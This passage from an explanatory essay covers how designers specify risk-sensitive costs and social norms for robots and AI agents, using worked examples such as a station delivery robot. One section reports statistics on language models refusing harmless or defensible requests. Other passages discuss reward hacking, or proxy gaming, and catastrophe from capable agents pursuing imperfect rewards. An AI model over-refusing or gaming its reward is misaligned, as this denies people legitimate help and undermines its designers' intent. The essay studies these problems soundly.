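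Majumdar and Pavone are less sure that the two properties about combining costs apply to low-level control. A humanoid robot can't treat keeping its torso upright and keeping its gaze on a target as separate tasks, so it isn't clear what a separate deposit for each would mean.

A measure can have all six properties and still rank routes inconsistently during a trip. Suppose that halfway across the hall, the robot will see whether the queue is standing still or shuffling forward, which are equally likely. If the queue is still, the direct route costs 10. If it is shuffling, the direct route has a 25% chance of costing 20 and otherwise costs 0. A detour always costs 11. The designer uses CVaR with $\alpha = 50\%$.

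Halfway across, the direct route has a CVaR of 10 in either case, so the robot would take it. Before setting out, however, the worst half of outcomes consists of the 12.5% that cost 20 and another 37.5% that cost 10. Their average cost is 12.5, so the robot takes the detour, even though it would prefer the direct route whatever it saw halfway across.

*Time consistency* rules this out. If one option is less risky than another in every situation that could arise at the next step, it must also be less risky now. Majumdar and Pavone add that a decision shouldn't depend on events that can no longer happen. A designer can meet both requirements by applying the risk measure $\rho$ one step at a time, working back from the end:

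$$Z_0 + \rho\big(Z_1 + \rho(Z_2 + \dots + \rho(Z_N))\big)$$

In the example, the robot first works out a CVaR of 10 for each type of queue. It then takes the CVaR of those two results, which is also 10, and goes direct. But this number is hard to explain to a station manager, who can understand "the average of the worst 10% of trips" more easily than the worst 10% of a quantity that is itself a worst 10%. Repeated steps can also make the robot very cautious, since two steps at 10% can put all the weight on outcomes with a 1% chance.

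*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) builds this step-by-step measure into three standard planning algorithms for agents that can't observe everything relevant. On benchmark problems, bad outcomes were less severe with the new versions than with the originals. Here too, $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary planning, and lowering $\alpha$ makes the agent more cautious.

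### Treating the written reward as evidence

None of these measures helps if the harm isn't penalised. If the designer forgot to penalise crossing a queue, the agent receives no penalty for crossing one, even in the worst 10% of outcomes.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. A designer usually has certain settings in mind and checks that the reward produces good behaviour there. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those settings, but it gives little evidence about anything that never came up in them.

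Their method describes each trajectory by a list of features $\phi$, such as travel time and number of crossings, and computes its reward as a weighted sum of them. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights that the designer wrote and $w^*$ the weights of the true objective. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it optimises $\tilde{w}$ in the settings the designer had in mind. The method assumes that the designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there:

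$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\big)$$

The number $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around to give the probability of each possible true objective:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\big)}{\tilde{Z}(w^*)}\; P(w^*)$$

$P(w^*)$ is the probability of $w^*$ before seeing the written reward. $\tilde{Z}(w^*)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so the posterior probability depends on how well the written reward does compared with the alternatives.

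Suppose the true penalty for the delivery robot crossing a queue is either 0 or 12, with equal probability, and the designer wrote 0. If the designer had only empty halls in mind, both penalties lead to the same behaviour, so writing 0 gives no evidence about the true penalty and each value is still 50% likely. Now suppose the designer had in mind the hall with the queue, where going through takes 10 seconds and going round takes 18. If the true penalty were 12, writing 0 would give a total cost of 22 instead of 18. With $\beta = 0.5$, a designer would make that mistake only 12% of the time, and the probability that the true penalty is 12 drops to about 11%.

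The robot still has to turn these probabilities into a choice. Averaging over the possible rewards is the same as planning with their mean, which throws the uncertainty away. In the empty-hall case, the mean penalty is 6, so the robot goes through the queue for a total of 16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights and choose the trajectory that does best under the worst of them:

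$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w}\; w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory. With a penalty of 12, going through has a cost of 22, so the robot goes round. The worst case does not depend on probabilities here either, so the robot would still go round if a penalty of 12 were only 11% likely. Averaging over the worst half instead would give a penalty of 12 for the designer who pictured only empty halls and 2.6 for the one who pictured the queue. Only the first exceeds the 8 seconds that the robot saves by going through.

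### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid world. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and pictures a world that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot operates in maps where 5% of the ground is lava, which the designer forgot about. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot touched lava.

They tried four versions:

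- **Missing penalty.** The robot can recognise lava, but the designer's reward was written for maps without it.
- **Misleading sensors.** Two sensors always agreed in the designer's world, but lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
- **Raw measurements.** The robot has no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The designer fits a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
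- **Classified terrain.** Software labels each square as dirt, grass or target before the robot evaluates it, so it gives lava one of these labels.

A robot that followed the written reward literally often drove into the lava. With inverse reward design and worst-case planning, the robot reliably avoided the lava in the first two versions. In the sensor version, it went to a target that both sensors recognised. It also did well with raw measurements, although neither the designer nor the software had any concept of lava. Classified terrain was much harder for every method, because the software sometimes labelled lava as the target.

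Two planning choices made a large difference. Taking the worst reward separately at each step worked better than taking one worst reward for the whole trip, because no single sampled reward then had to be bad for every kind of unfamiliar ground. The robot also needed a reference point for comparing plans, because adding the same constant to a feature of every trajectory doesn't affect the best choice under a single reward but can change which choice has the best worst case. Comparing each plan with typical behaviour in the designer's world worked best, probably because the new maps were similar to that world. Using the starting position as the reference would make a very uncertain robot stay put.

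The experiment used simulated designers and small maps, and the method has to solve many planning problems to infer the reward. The method also assumes that some weighted sum of the features is close to the true objective, which is impossible if the robot records queues only as obstacles. The robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even good things like the giant pot of gold in the researchers' example. The researchers suggest that the robot should ask the designer instead.

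### What later work added

Follow-up work in 2018 gathered more evidence from designers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the software pick the most informative questions, which ask the designer to compare reward functions. This substantially outperformed the original method in new environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines the rewards, treating each as a separate piece of evidence. Both methods benefit from varied settings, which is a reason to help designers find edge cases.

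*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows one way to act on the uncertainty. In a small grid, an agent knows the reward of every square except one, which lies on a shortcut. The shortcut has an average value of 8.0 and the way round 5.2, so an agent that compares averages takes the shortcut. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the average, the shortcut's score falls to 2.7 and the agent goes round. This rule is simple, but like the variance measure, it can reject an option that is never worse than the alternative.

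*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a risk measure with the first four of Majumdar and Pavone's properties to a probability distribution over models of the world, including different rewards. The same calculation can therefore account for uncertainty about both how the world works and what the reward is.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several value estimators, collects several ratings of each action, and discounts the reward during training if either the estimates or the ratings vary widely. In tests on grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated raters, this reduced cases of proxy gaming by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods. The method assumes that larger errors in the reward come with more disagreement, which is doubtful for a forgotten norm. If none of the raters thinks about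 queues, they may all give the shortcut the same high score.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that caution about the reward matters more as agents become more capable. The paper studies fixed rewards that depend only on outcomes. A robot with an untrained, random policy would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random reward would reshape the world to maximise it, probably with disastrous results. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an imperfect reward also leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The proof covers rewards learned from data as well as those written by hand, so collecting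 some more ratings wouldn't be enough.

### Robots that freeze

Caution can also stop a robot from doing its job. Suppose that crossing a crowded hall takes 20 seconds, which adds 20 to the cost, and carries a 5% risk of a collision, with a penalty of 1,000. Standing still until the trip times out has a cost of 100. The average cost of crossing is $20 + 50 = 70$, so a robot that minimizes average cost crosses. Under CVaR at 10%, the cost of crossing is $20 + 500 = 520$, so a robot that minimizes CVaR stays where it is. If the designer doubles the penalty to be safe, the average cost of crossing rises to 120, and the robot that minimizes average cost stays where it is too.

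Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. *TASC* (2026) attributes it to planners that don't account for people making room. In a dense crowd, such a planner finds a possible collision on every path, although people would step aside if the robot moved slowly forward. Making the planner more cautious about collisions worsens the problem, but a better model of how people react would reduce the risk it predicts.

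*HiCrowd* (2026) measures freezing as the share of time steps in which the robot's speed reaches zero, while *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) counts steps below a low speed. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal warn that large collision penalties can encourage freezing. They trained a robot with at most 16 pedestrians, then simulated it among 11 to 21 in a space of 3 by 3 metres. Their reward includes a personal-space cost that gives each person less weight as crowding increases, so that the total doesn't grow just because more people are near.

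They compared the trained robots with ORCA, a widely used method that calculates collision-free speeds by assuming each party does half the avoiding. Unlike the trained robots, ORCA received the exact position and speed of every pedestrian.

| Method | Reached goal without collision, 11 pedestrians | Same, 21 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 95.2% | 74.8% |
| Trained, no personal-space cost | 95.8% | 79.6% |
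| Trained, ordinary personal-space cost | 97.8% | 80.4% |
| Trained, cost adjusted for crowding | 96.2% | 86.4% |

ORCA froze more often as the crowd grew, while the robot with the adjusted cost froze in fewer than 1% of steps at every density. The inputs mattered even more than the cost. The trained robot received details of only a fixed number of its nearest neighbours. When the researchers removed that limit, its success rate among 21 pedestrians dropped to 2%. The pedestrians followed simple rules, so real crowds may be easier or harder to navigate.

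A frozen robot can also break norms, for instance by blocking a doorway. A car that stops in a traffic lane whenever its software is uncertain has little chance of hitting anything, but it holds up everyone behind it. A cost function that counts only the car's own collisions and delay leaves out most of this harm. The designer has to include the delay to others in the cost function before any risk measure can weigh it against a collision.

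### Assistants that refuse

Language models have a similar problem when they refuse harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts that look harmful but are safe. A separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so changing the model's reward would leave nearly three-quarters of these failures in place.

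Sometimes the request does involve breaking a rule, but the rule doesn't deserve to be followed. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests that involve breaking a rule, with a language model's help. A control group of requests concerned fair rules. In the others, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from someone without authority, was unfairly applied, or had a justified exception. They tested 18 model configurations, including the GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 families.

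The models failed to help in 75.4% of the cases where breaking the rule was defensible. Some of those requests needed dangerous knowledge, but the rate was still 59.6% among the rest. In 57.5% of the defensible cases, the models discussed the reason why the rule might not apply, often before declining anyway. (Human reviewers found that the automated judge was too generous in crediting models with such discussion, so the true figure is probably lower.)

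Making models more willing to help isn't enough to fix this. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the defensible requests, the highest share, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade fair rules. The GPT-5.4 models helped with only 8% to 11% of the defensible ones. If a designer changes only the penalty for helping someone break a rule, one kind of mistake becomes less common and the other more common. To reduce both, the designer needs a model that can tell the two kinds of request apart and respond to them differently.

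*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) adds the missing penalty for refusal to training. On harmless prompts, the model's reward is the average of two scores, one for a helpful answer and one for not refusing. This resembles penalizing the delivery robot for standing still. The method depends on developers labelling the prompts correctly, which is hardest in cases like those that Pattison and colleagues studied.

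### Whose attitude to risk should the agent have?

The right amount of caution may depend on whom the agent represents. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the *moral proxy problem*, where "proxy" means a person's representative. An agent might represent the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a driver, or those who control many agents at once, such as designers and regulators.

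In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second would save more lives on average, 1.5 against 1, but Thoma expects that many people would choose the first, and she finds that neither irrational nor immoral. An agent that maximised the average number of lives saved would have to choose the second even if the chance of saving three were only 34%.

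In another example, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling by the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% risk of killing that person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% risk of killing two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average (0.002 versus 0.003), yet many drivers would stay to rule out killing two people.

Thoma argues, however, that choosing the cautious option would be unreasonable for someone who decides how all such agents behave. If rescue centres face 100 independent choices of this kind, always taking the certain option saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Over 100,000 lane decisions, changing lanes leads to 200 deaths on average instead of 300. So agents should be risk-neutral if they represent designers or society, but sometimes need to be risk-averse if they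 represent individuals.

The same applies to the delivery robot's two routes. A courier making one trip might reasonably take route B to be sure of not bumping into anyone. Over 1,000 trips, route B has a total cost of 3,000, while route A's total averages 2,000 and has less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding route B's.

Thoma rejects the reply that individuals would agree to a common policy if they thought about it, as they might with rules that prevent traffic jams. She argues that such agreements work when each person's outcome depends on what others do. In her examples, one driver's outcome doesn't depend on other drivers' choices, so a risk-averse driver gains nothing from having everyone's car take the gamble. Even if users and designers share responsibility, someone must still decide whether to program the car for one decision or for 100,000.

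She sees drawbacks to both options. If agents follow individual attitudes to risk, more people will almost certainly die. If they follow the designer's view, companies and governments take over choices that used to belong to individuals, and users have to live with decisions they would never have made. Letting users set their own level of risk would respect reasonable disagreement. When designers don't know a user's attitude, one principle is to assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

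Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* addresses similar questions for AI agents that act with little supervision. It contrasts an agent that serves as its user's proxy with one that is more like an off-the-shelf tool. It also considers developers, since a reckless agent can expose them to legal and moral liability. To match a user's attitude to risk, developers need reliable information about it, and some ways of getting that information are much better than others.

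Both positions leave out the person the robot bumps into, who is neither its user nor its designer. Thoma notes that averages don't show how risks are distributed, so the same few people could bear most of them. A limit on the average number of crossings would also allow this.

The case for risk neutrality also requires the choices to be independent, as Thoma specifies. A fault in shared software breaks this condition. Suppose there is a 5% chance that every robot misjudges the space behind the queue and bumps someone on all 1,000 trips, and that otherwise no robot bumps anyone. Route A still costs 2,000 on average, but the worst 10% of outcomes now average 20,000, against 3,000 for route B. A mistake in the cost function is also a shared fault, because every robot has the same function. So a company could reasonably be risk-neutral about isolated accidents but very cautious about its cost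 function being wrong.

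## Learning the cost from people, sanctions and written principles

A designer who isn't sure how large the queue penalty should be can estimate it from how people behave, what they object to, or written principles. Each source tends to produce its own kind of error, and with each the designer still has to decide whose approval counts.

### Learning from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour and looks for the reward that best explains it. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) traces the method to papers by Ng and Russell in 2000 and Abbeel and Ng in 2004. Inverse reward design instead starts with a reward that a designer wrote.

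Suppose the designer films 100 human couriers crossing the station hall. Going round the queue takes 8 seconds longer than going through it, and 90 of the couriers go round. The designer assumes that all of them attach the same penalty $w$ to crossing, and that they usually pick the route with the lower total cost:

$$P(\text{round}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(w - 8)\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the couriers pick the lower-cost route. The penalty that best fits the film is 12.4 if $\beta = 0.5$ and 16.8 if $\beta = 0.25$. Film of a single queue can't determine both $\beta$ and the penalty, so the designer has to assume a value for $\beta$ or film queues with detours of different lengths.

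The calculation also assumes that the couriers went round because of the queue norm, but they may have been pushing trolleys that didn't fit between two people. Arnold and colleagues make this kind of objection to inverse reinforcement learning in general, arguing that behaviour doesn't show which rule a person is following, or why. Someone in a line can explain that they are waiting for a ticket, or how a line works, but a reward inferred from watching them contains neither explanation. People can also follow the same norm in different ways, such as helping somebody in pain by calling a nurse or by holding their hand.

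Excuses that the demonstrations leave out cause a similar problem. If the film doesn't show a passenger waving a courier through, the courier looks like someone who ignores queues. Some demonstrators really do ignore the norm, and the method copies them too. Arnold and colleagues describe a simulated shopper that steals when it is unlikely to get caught. An agent that infers a reward from the shopper's behaviour will learn to shoplift. Finally, people rarely demonstrate what to do in situations they avoid.

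One reply is to infer a rule, rather than a reward, from the behaviour. Arnold and colleagues suggest this themselves, and *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) takes up the idea. Its method finds the temporal-logic formula that best explains a set of trajectories. An instructor can read and correct the formula, which can express norms that depend on the order of events. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) looks for the most probable specification given the demonstrations. It also describes a related method that prefers formulas a skilled agent would break much less often than an agent acting at random. This excludes trivial rules such as "never drive up the wall", which even a robot acting at random obeys.

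These replies address readability and memory, but only partly answer the original objection. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, users define the basic events from which formulas are built. If nobody has defined "wave" as an event, no formula can contain the exception for people who are waved through. And if every courier who went round was also pushing a trolley, "don't cross queues" and "don't take trolleys through gaps" fit the film equally well. The paper's method gives each candidate formula a probability, so the designer can at least see that both rules remain plausible and film some couriers without trolleys.

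Narrow examples cause errors even when the norm they show is clear. *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* trained a neural network to mark queues and groups on a robot's cost map, using half a million artificial examples instead of human demonstrations. A program drew a U-shaped barrier around an imaginary queue and then placed the people inside it. The network learned to infer the barrier from the people. Its training examples had queues of two to five people, while the 400 test maps had queues of up to 15. The robot's planned path joined the queue properly on 95.75% of the test maps.

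However, all the training queues were roughly straight. The network often failed when someone stood more than a metre out of line, and began to fail when the gaps between people reached about 3 m. It could also mistake a group chatting near the robot's goal for a queue. It had learned the program's definition of a queue, and training on film from a station where queues never bend would probably leave the same weakness.

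Some researchers train robots to copy people's movements directly, without inferring a cost. Kartal, Kilic and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learning with Graph Representations for Social Robot Navigation*, argue that handwritten rewards reduce social behaviour to static criteria. They also point out that errors build up in imitation, and they designed their method to limit this. A robot that drifts slightly off a demonstrated path soon reaches positions that no demonstrator was in. *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination* (2026) raises the broader concern that the behaviour of learned systems is hard to predict or guarantee. A learned cost map is easier to check, because the designer can inspect it for a barrier around the queue.

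Whichever method designers use, they have to choose whom to film. Couriers are paid to hurry, so a penalty estimated from couriers is likely to be lower than one estimated from passengers with time to spare.

### Learning from compliance and sanctions

A robot can also learn a norm by watching many people at once and inferring which rules would explain their behavior. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that work this way. A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several agents, each with its own reward. The learner assumes that everyone pursues their own interests while following a shared set of norms. If people keep acting against their own interests in the same way, the learner may infer that a norm is the reason.

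The learner starts with a list of candidate norms and a probability for each. Whenever it sees someone act, it updates the probability of each norm $\nu$ with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\nu \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \nu)\; P(\nu)$$

Suppose the delivery robot initially gives a norm against crossing queues a probability of 10%. In its model, 95% of people go round a queue if the norm exists, but only 20% do if it doesn't, because going through is quicker. Each person the robot sees go round multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. The probability rises to 35% after one person, 71% after two and 98% after four. If a fifth person cuts through, it drops to 78%.

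The agent then subtracts the expected cost of breaking norms from its ordinary reward:

$$R' = R - \sum_{\nu} P(\nu)\, C(\nu)\, \nu(h)$$

Here $\nu(h)$ is 1 if the agent's history $h$ breaks the norm and 0 otherwise, and $C(\nu)$ is the penalty for breaking it. With a penalty of 20, crossing has an expected cost of 7 after the robot has watched one person and 14 after two. Crossing saves 8 seconds, so the robot crosses in the first case and goes round in the second. In their experiments, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used simpler rules, such as having an agent obey a norm once the norm's probability passed a threshold.

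The method was tested in a simulated world where agents pick apples, which regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed up to five norms, such as cleaning the river when it was more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and chose from 68 candidate norms. With all five norms in force, it learned 83% of them on average. Earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error needed millions of steps.

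But only 32% of the norms that the newcomer accepted were real. When just one norm was in force, the figure fell to 6%. Some false norms came from coincidences. The agents cleaned the river so regularly that the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was more than 55% dirty, and it concluded that moving then was forbidden. Similarly, if nobody has any reason to go to a corner of the hall, a robot in the station could conclude that the corner is off limits. Other false norms came from overlapping candidates, such as one rule for when the river is more than 30% dirty and another for when it is more than 40% dirty.

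The opposite error occurred with norms that are hard to keep. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, but often couldn't catch up with them. After 300 steps the newcomer still gave this norm a probability of only 0.4. It couldn't distinguish people who try and fail from people who have no such duty.

Agents that learn from each other can create norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no norms in force, and the group settled on a shared set anyway. Many of these norms served no purpose. A company with dozens of robots in one station should therefore make sure they learn from the passengers, not from one another.

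These agents learned without any sanctions. Sanctions would give the agent more evidence about which norms exist and a reason to comply. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language-model agents learn from both compliance and sanctions.

The researchers invented 50 arbitrary norms so that a model couldn't simply recall the answer from its training data. The norms fall into four families:

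- **Access** (12 norms): where an agent may go, such as which exit it may use.
- **Procedure** (11 norms): how or when it may move, such as only on certain turns.
- **Coordination** (16 norms): how to queue, for example in a zigzag or an L-shape.
- **Allocation** (11 norms): who gets a shared resource, such as the order in which agents may take seats.

The newcomer enters a small grid world, such as a café or a post office, with five to nine other agents. It has two goals, for example to order at the counter and then leave. An agent that breaks the norm can still complete the move, but a red X appears on it for one step, where everyone can see it. The newcomer's reward is:

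$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\omega$$

Here $\omega$ is 1 if the community sanctions the newcomer at that step and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty.

After 200 steps, the newcomer writes down what it believes the norm is. It then enters new episodes with only this belief to guide it. Li and colleagues designed each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A run counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes both goals without violating the norm.

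| Newcomer | Goals completed | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout | Queueing norms only, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% | 91.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 100% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

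GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty was in working out the norm. The human figure covers 25 of the norms and counts only the best attempt from about four people on each, so it overstates how well a typical person would do. It does show that people can solve most of the tasks.

The models' beliefs improved most after they were sanctioned themselves, less after another agent was sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It watched other agents make 173 moves that contradicted this belief without being sanctioned, and gave up the belief only after it was sanctioned itself. Most people in the study said they had relied on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

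Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some norms and tested it on different norms from the same family. The best of four training tasks raised its joint success from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others. Larger models may respond better to such training.

An agent that learns only from the sanctions it receives has to break a norm before it can learn it. A new delivery robot would cut through a queue at every station until somebody objected. The station would also give it worse evidence than the grid world, where sanctions are immediate, visible and always correct. A passenger might glare at the robot because their train is late, and most people who mind it cutting through the queue will say nothing.

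So the designer has to decide what counts as a sanction, who may impose one, and how large $\lambda$ should be. If the robot treats every angry shout as an equal sanction, it will learn the norms of the people who shout most often.

### Combining written rules with learned norms

Many places have both written rules, such as speed limits, and unwritten norms, such as how sharply it is polite to accelerate. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in one reward. The designer writes down the safety and legal rules, and the agent can't break them, because the software replaces any forbidden action with the closest permitted one. A second component learns from data what people usually do. The agent can depart from these learned norms, but doing so lowers its *reputation*, a number between 0 and 1.

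At each step, the software scores how well the agent's chosen action fits both sets of norms. The score $\delta_t$ is 1 for full compliance and falls to 0 when the action is further than a tolerance $\tau$ from what the norms allow. The reputation $w$ then changes as follows:

$$w_{t+1} = \min\big(w_t + \alpha\,(e^{w_t} - 1) + 0.001,\; \delta_t\big)$$

A breach lowers the agent's reputation at once. The reputation recovers only with further good behaviour, slowly at first and then faster, at a speed controlled by $\alpha$. An agent whose reputation has dropped to 0 needs four compliant steps to return to 1 when $\alpha = 10$, and 45 when $\alpha = 0.1$. Because the reputation is part of the state, the reward can depend on past behaviour.

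The agent's task reward $r$ depends on its reputation $w$. A positive reward becomes $w\,r$, and a negative one becomes $(2 - w)\,r$. If the agent's reputation is 0, positive rewards become zero and negative ones double.

Varys and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where a lawn lies between the agent and its goal. The goal is worth 100, each step costs 1, and the learned norm is to keep off the grass. These are the discounted returns of three routes:

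| Forgiveness | Worst shortcut across the lawn | Milder shortcut | Round the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 10$ (4 steps) | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| $\alpha = 5$ (5 steps) | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| $\alpha = 1.2$ (9 steps) | −8 | 27 | 67 |

Slower forgiveness lowers the return of the shortcuts and leaves the return of the polite route unchanged. A designer can therefore lower $\alpha$ until the polite route has the highest return.

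The table also shows that the penalty for a breach depends on when it happens, because an agent that breaks the norm early can recover its reputation before it reaches the goal. Suppose the delivery robot crosses a queue long before the end of its trip, with one step per second and $\alpha = 10$. Its time costs roughly double for four seconds, which adds about 4 to the total cost. Crossing saves 8, so the robot crosses, even though the people in the queue are just as annoyed as they would be near the end of the trip.

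The main experiment used a traffic simulator. The agent had to cross a junction as quickly as possible while giving way to a car with priority. The written rules covered priority and the speed limit. The learned norms covered acceleration and braking, with a tolerance of 1 km/h, and came from simulated drivers who stood in for people.

| Driver | Time steps to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 217–225 | Slowed down, waited, then crossed |
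| Written rules only | About 150 | Accelerated hard to avoid having to wait |
| Learned norms only | About 160 | Accelerated normally, then crossed without giving way |
| Both, $\alpha = 10$ or $0.5$ | About 200 | Still faster than people |
| Both, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 225 | Drove much like people |

With written rules alone, the agent drove legally but aggressively. With learned norms alone, it could break the habit of giving way, like any other habit, for a large enough reward. With both sets and slow forgiveness, its speed differed from that of the simulated people by only 0.8 km/h on average. The researchers tried three values of $\alpha$ to get this match, so the method works best where the designer already knows what good behaviour looks like and can compare the agent's behaviour with it.

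Varys and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recognise legal but antisocial behaviour if it occurs in the data. If one courier in the film shoves past people, the method treats shoving as acceptable. Counting how often each behaviour occurs might help. The designer also has to decide which norms belong in the unbreakable set, including whether queueing does.

Recent navigation models use larger data sets and a different mixture. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*, first trained a model to imitate routes from internet videos, simulations and real robots. They also had people mark where it is acceptable to walk in 1.2 million images. Then they used reinforcement learning with a reward of four parts: social compliance, similarity to an expert's route, smoothness and progress. The social part compares the average distance $d$ between the robot's path and the nearest forbidden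 ground with the same average for the expert:

$$R_{\text{social}} = \frac{2}{1 + \exp\big(-(d - d_{\text{expert}})/0.5\big)}$$

A robot earns 1 for keeping the same distance as the expert, 1.46 for staying half a metre farther away, and 0.54 for coming half a metre closer.

Guo and colleagues measured compliance as the share of the distance that the robot travelled on acceptable ground, counting failed trips as zero. Compliance was 78.2% after imitation alone and rose to 82.5% after reinforcement learning with all four parts of the reward. Without the social part, the robot took shortcuts and compliance fell to 61.4%, so further training on an incomplete reward had undone some of what the model learned by imitating people.

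This norm is narrower than the word "social" suggests. The people who marked the images followed written guidelines, under which sidewalks and crosswalks are acceptable places to drive, but lawns and cycle lanes are not. Indoors, any floor without an obstacle on it is acceptable, including the gap between two people in the station queue. Guo and colleagues note that their reward relies on handwritten rules and suggest that vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, could supply richer ones.

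Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025), in *SocialNav-MoE*, train a vision-language model to describe the right action, with a reward based on how close its sentence is in meaning to a reference sentence. On 60 test images, the trained model scored 0.506 on this measure, against 0.254 for GPT-4o without such training. The comparison favours the trained model because the test used the same measure as the reward, though the trained model also scored higher on two other measures of similarity. The reward is a weak stand-in for a norm, because very similar sentences, such as "Pass behind the last person" and "Pass in front of the last person", can differ in whether the action they describe is polite.

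### Principles graded by a language model

Designers can also leave the norm in ordinary language, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could judge whether behaviour complies with it. For agents that work mainly with text, researchers now often do this with a *rubric*, a list of items that a grader marks yes or no. Researchers proposed a forerunner, rule-based rewards for language-model safety, in 2024, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites this work.

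Suppose the delivery company has an assistant that answers messages. A man writes that his colleague is ill and asks how he can collect her parcel. The assistant can see that the parcel is at the ticket office and contains insulin, and it can see her home address. The company's principle is to tell people what they need for their task and nothing that the customer would expect to stay private. A designer might turn that into four items:

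| Item | Weight | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Says where the parcel is | 3 | Requirement |
| Says what he has to bring | 1 | Requirement |
| Keeps the contents private | 4 | Pitfall to avoid |
| Keeps the home address private | 2 | Pitfall to avoid |

A language model, the judge, reads each answer and sets $m_k$ to 1 if the answer meets item $k$ and to 0 if not. *MetaRubric* (2026) combines the verdicts like this:

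$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k - B}{P}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, $B$ is the total weight of the pitfalls (6 in this case), and $P$ is the total weight of the requirements (4). An answer that avoids every pitfall but does nothing useful gets 0, and a perfect answer gets 1. Four possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the place and what to bring | (10 − 6)/4 | 1 |
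| Does the same, but mentions the insulin | (6 − 6)/4 | 0 |
| Does the same, but adds her home address | (8 − 6)/4 | 0.5 |
| Declines to help | (6 − 6)/4 | 0 |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to the same message and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Here the average is 0.375. The answer that reveals the home address scores above average, so this round of training makes it more likely. The weights determine how much reward from other terms outweighs a loss of privacy, just as the size of a penalty determines how much reward outweighs crossing a queue. The designer may not have noticed what trade-off the weights set.

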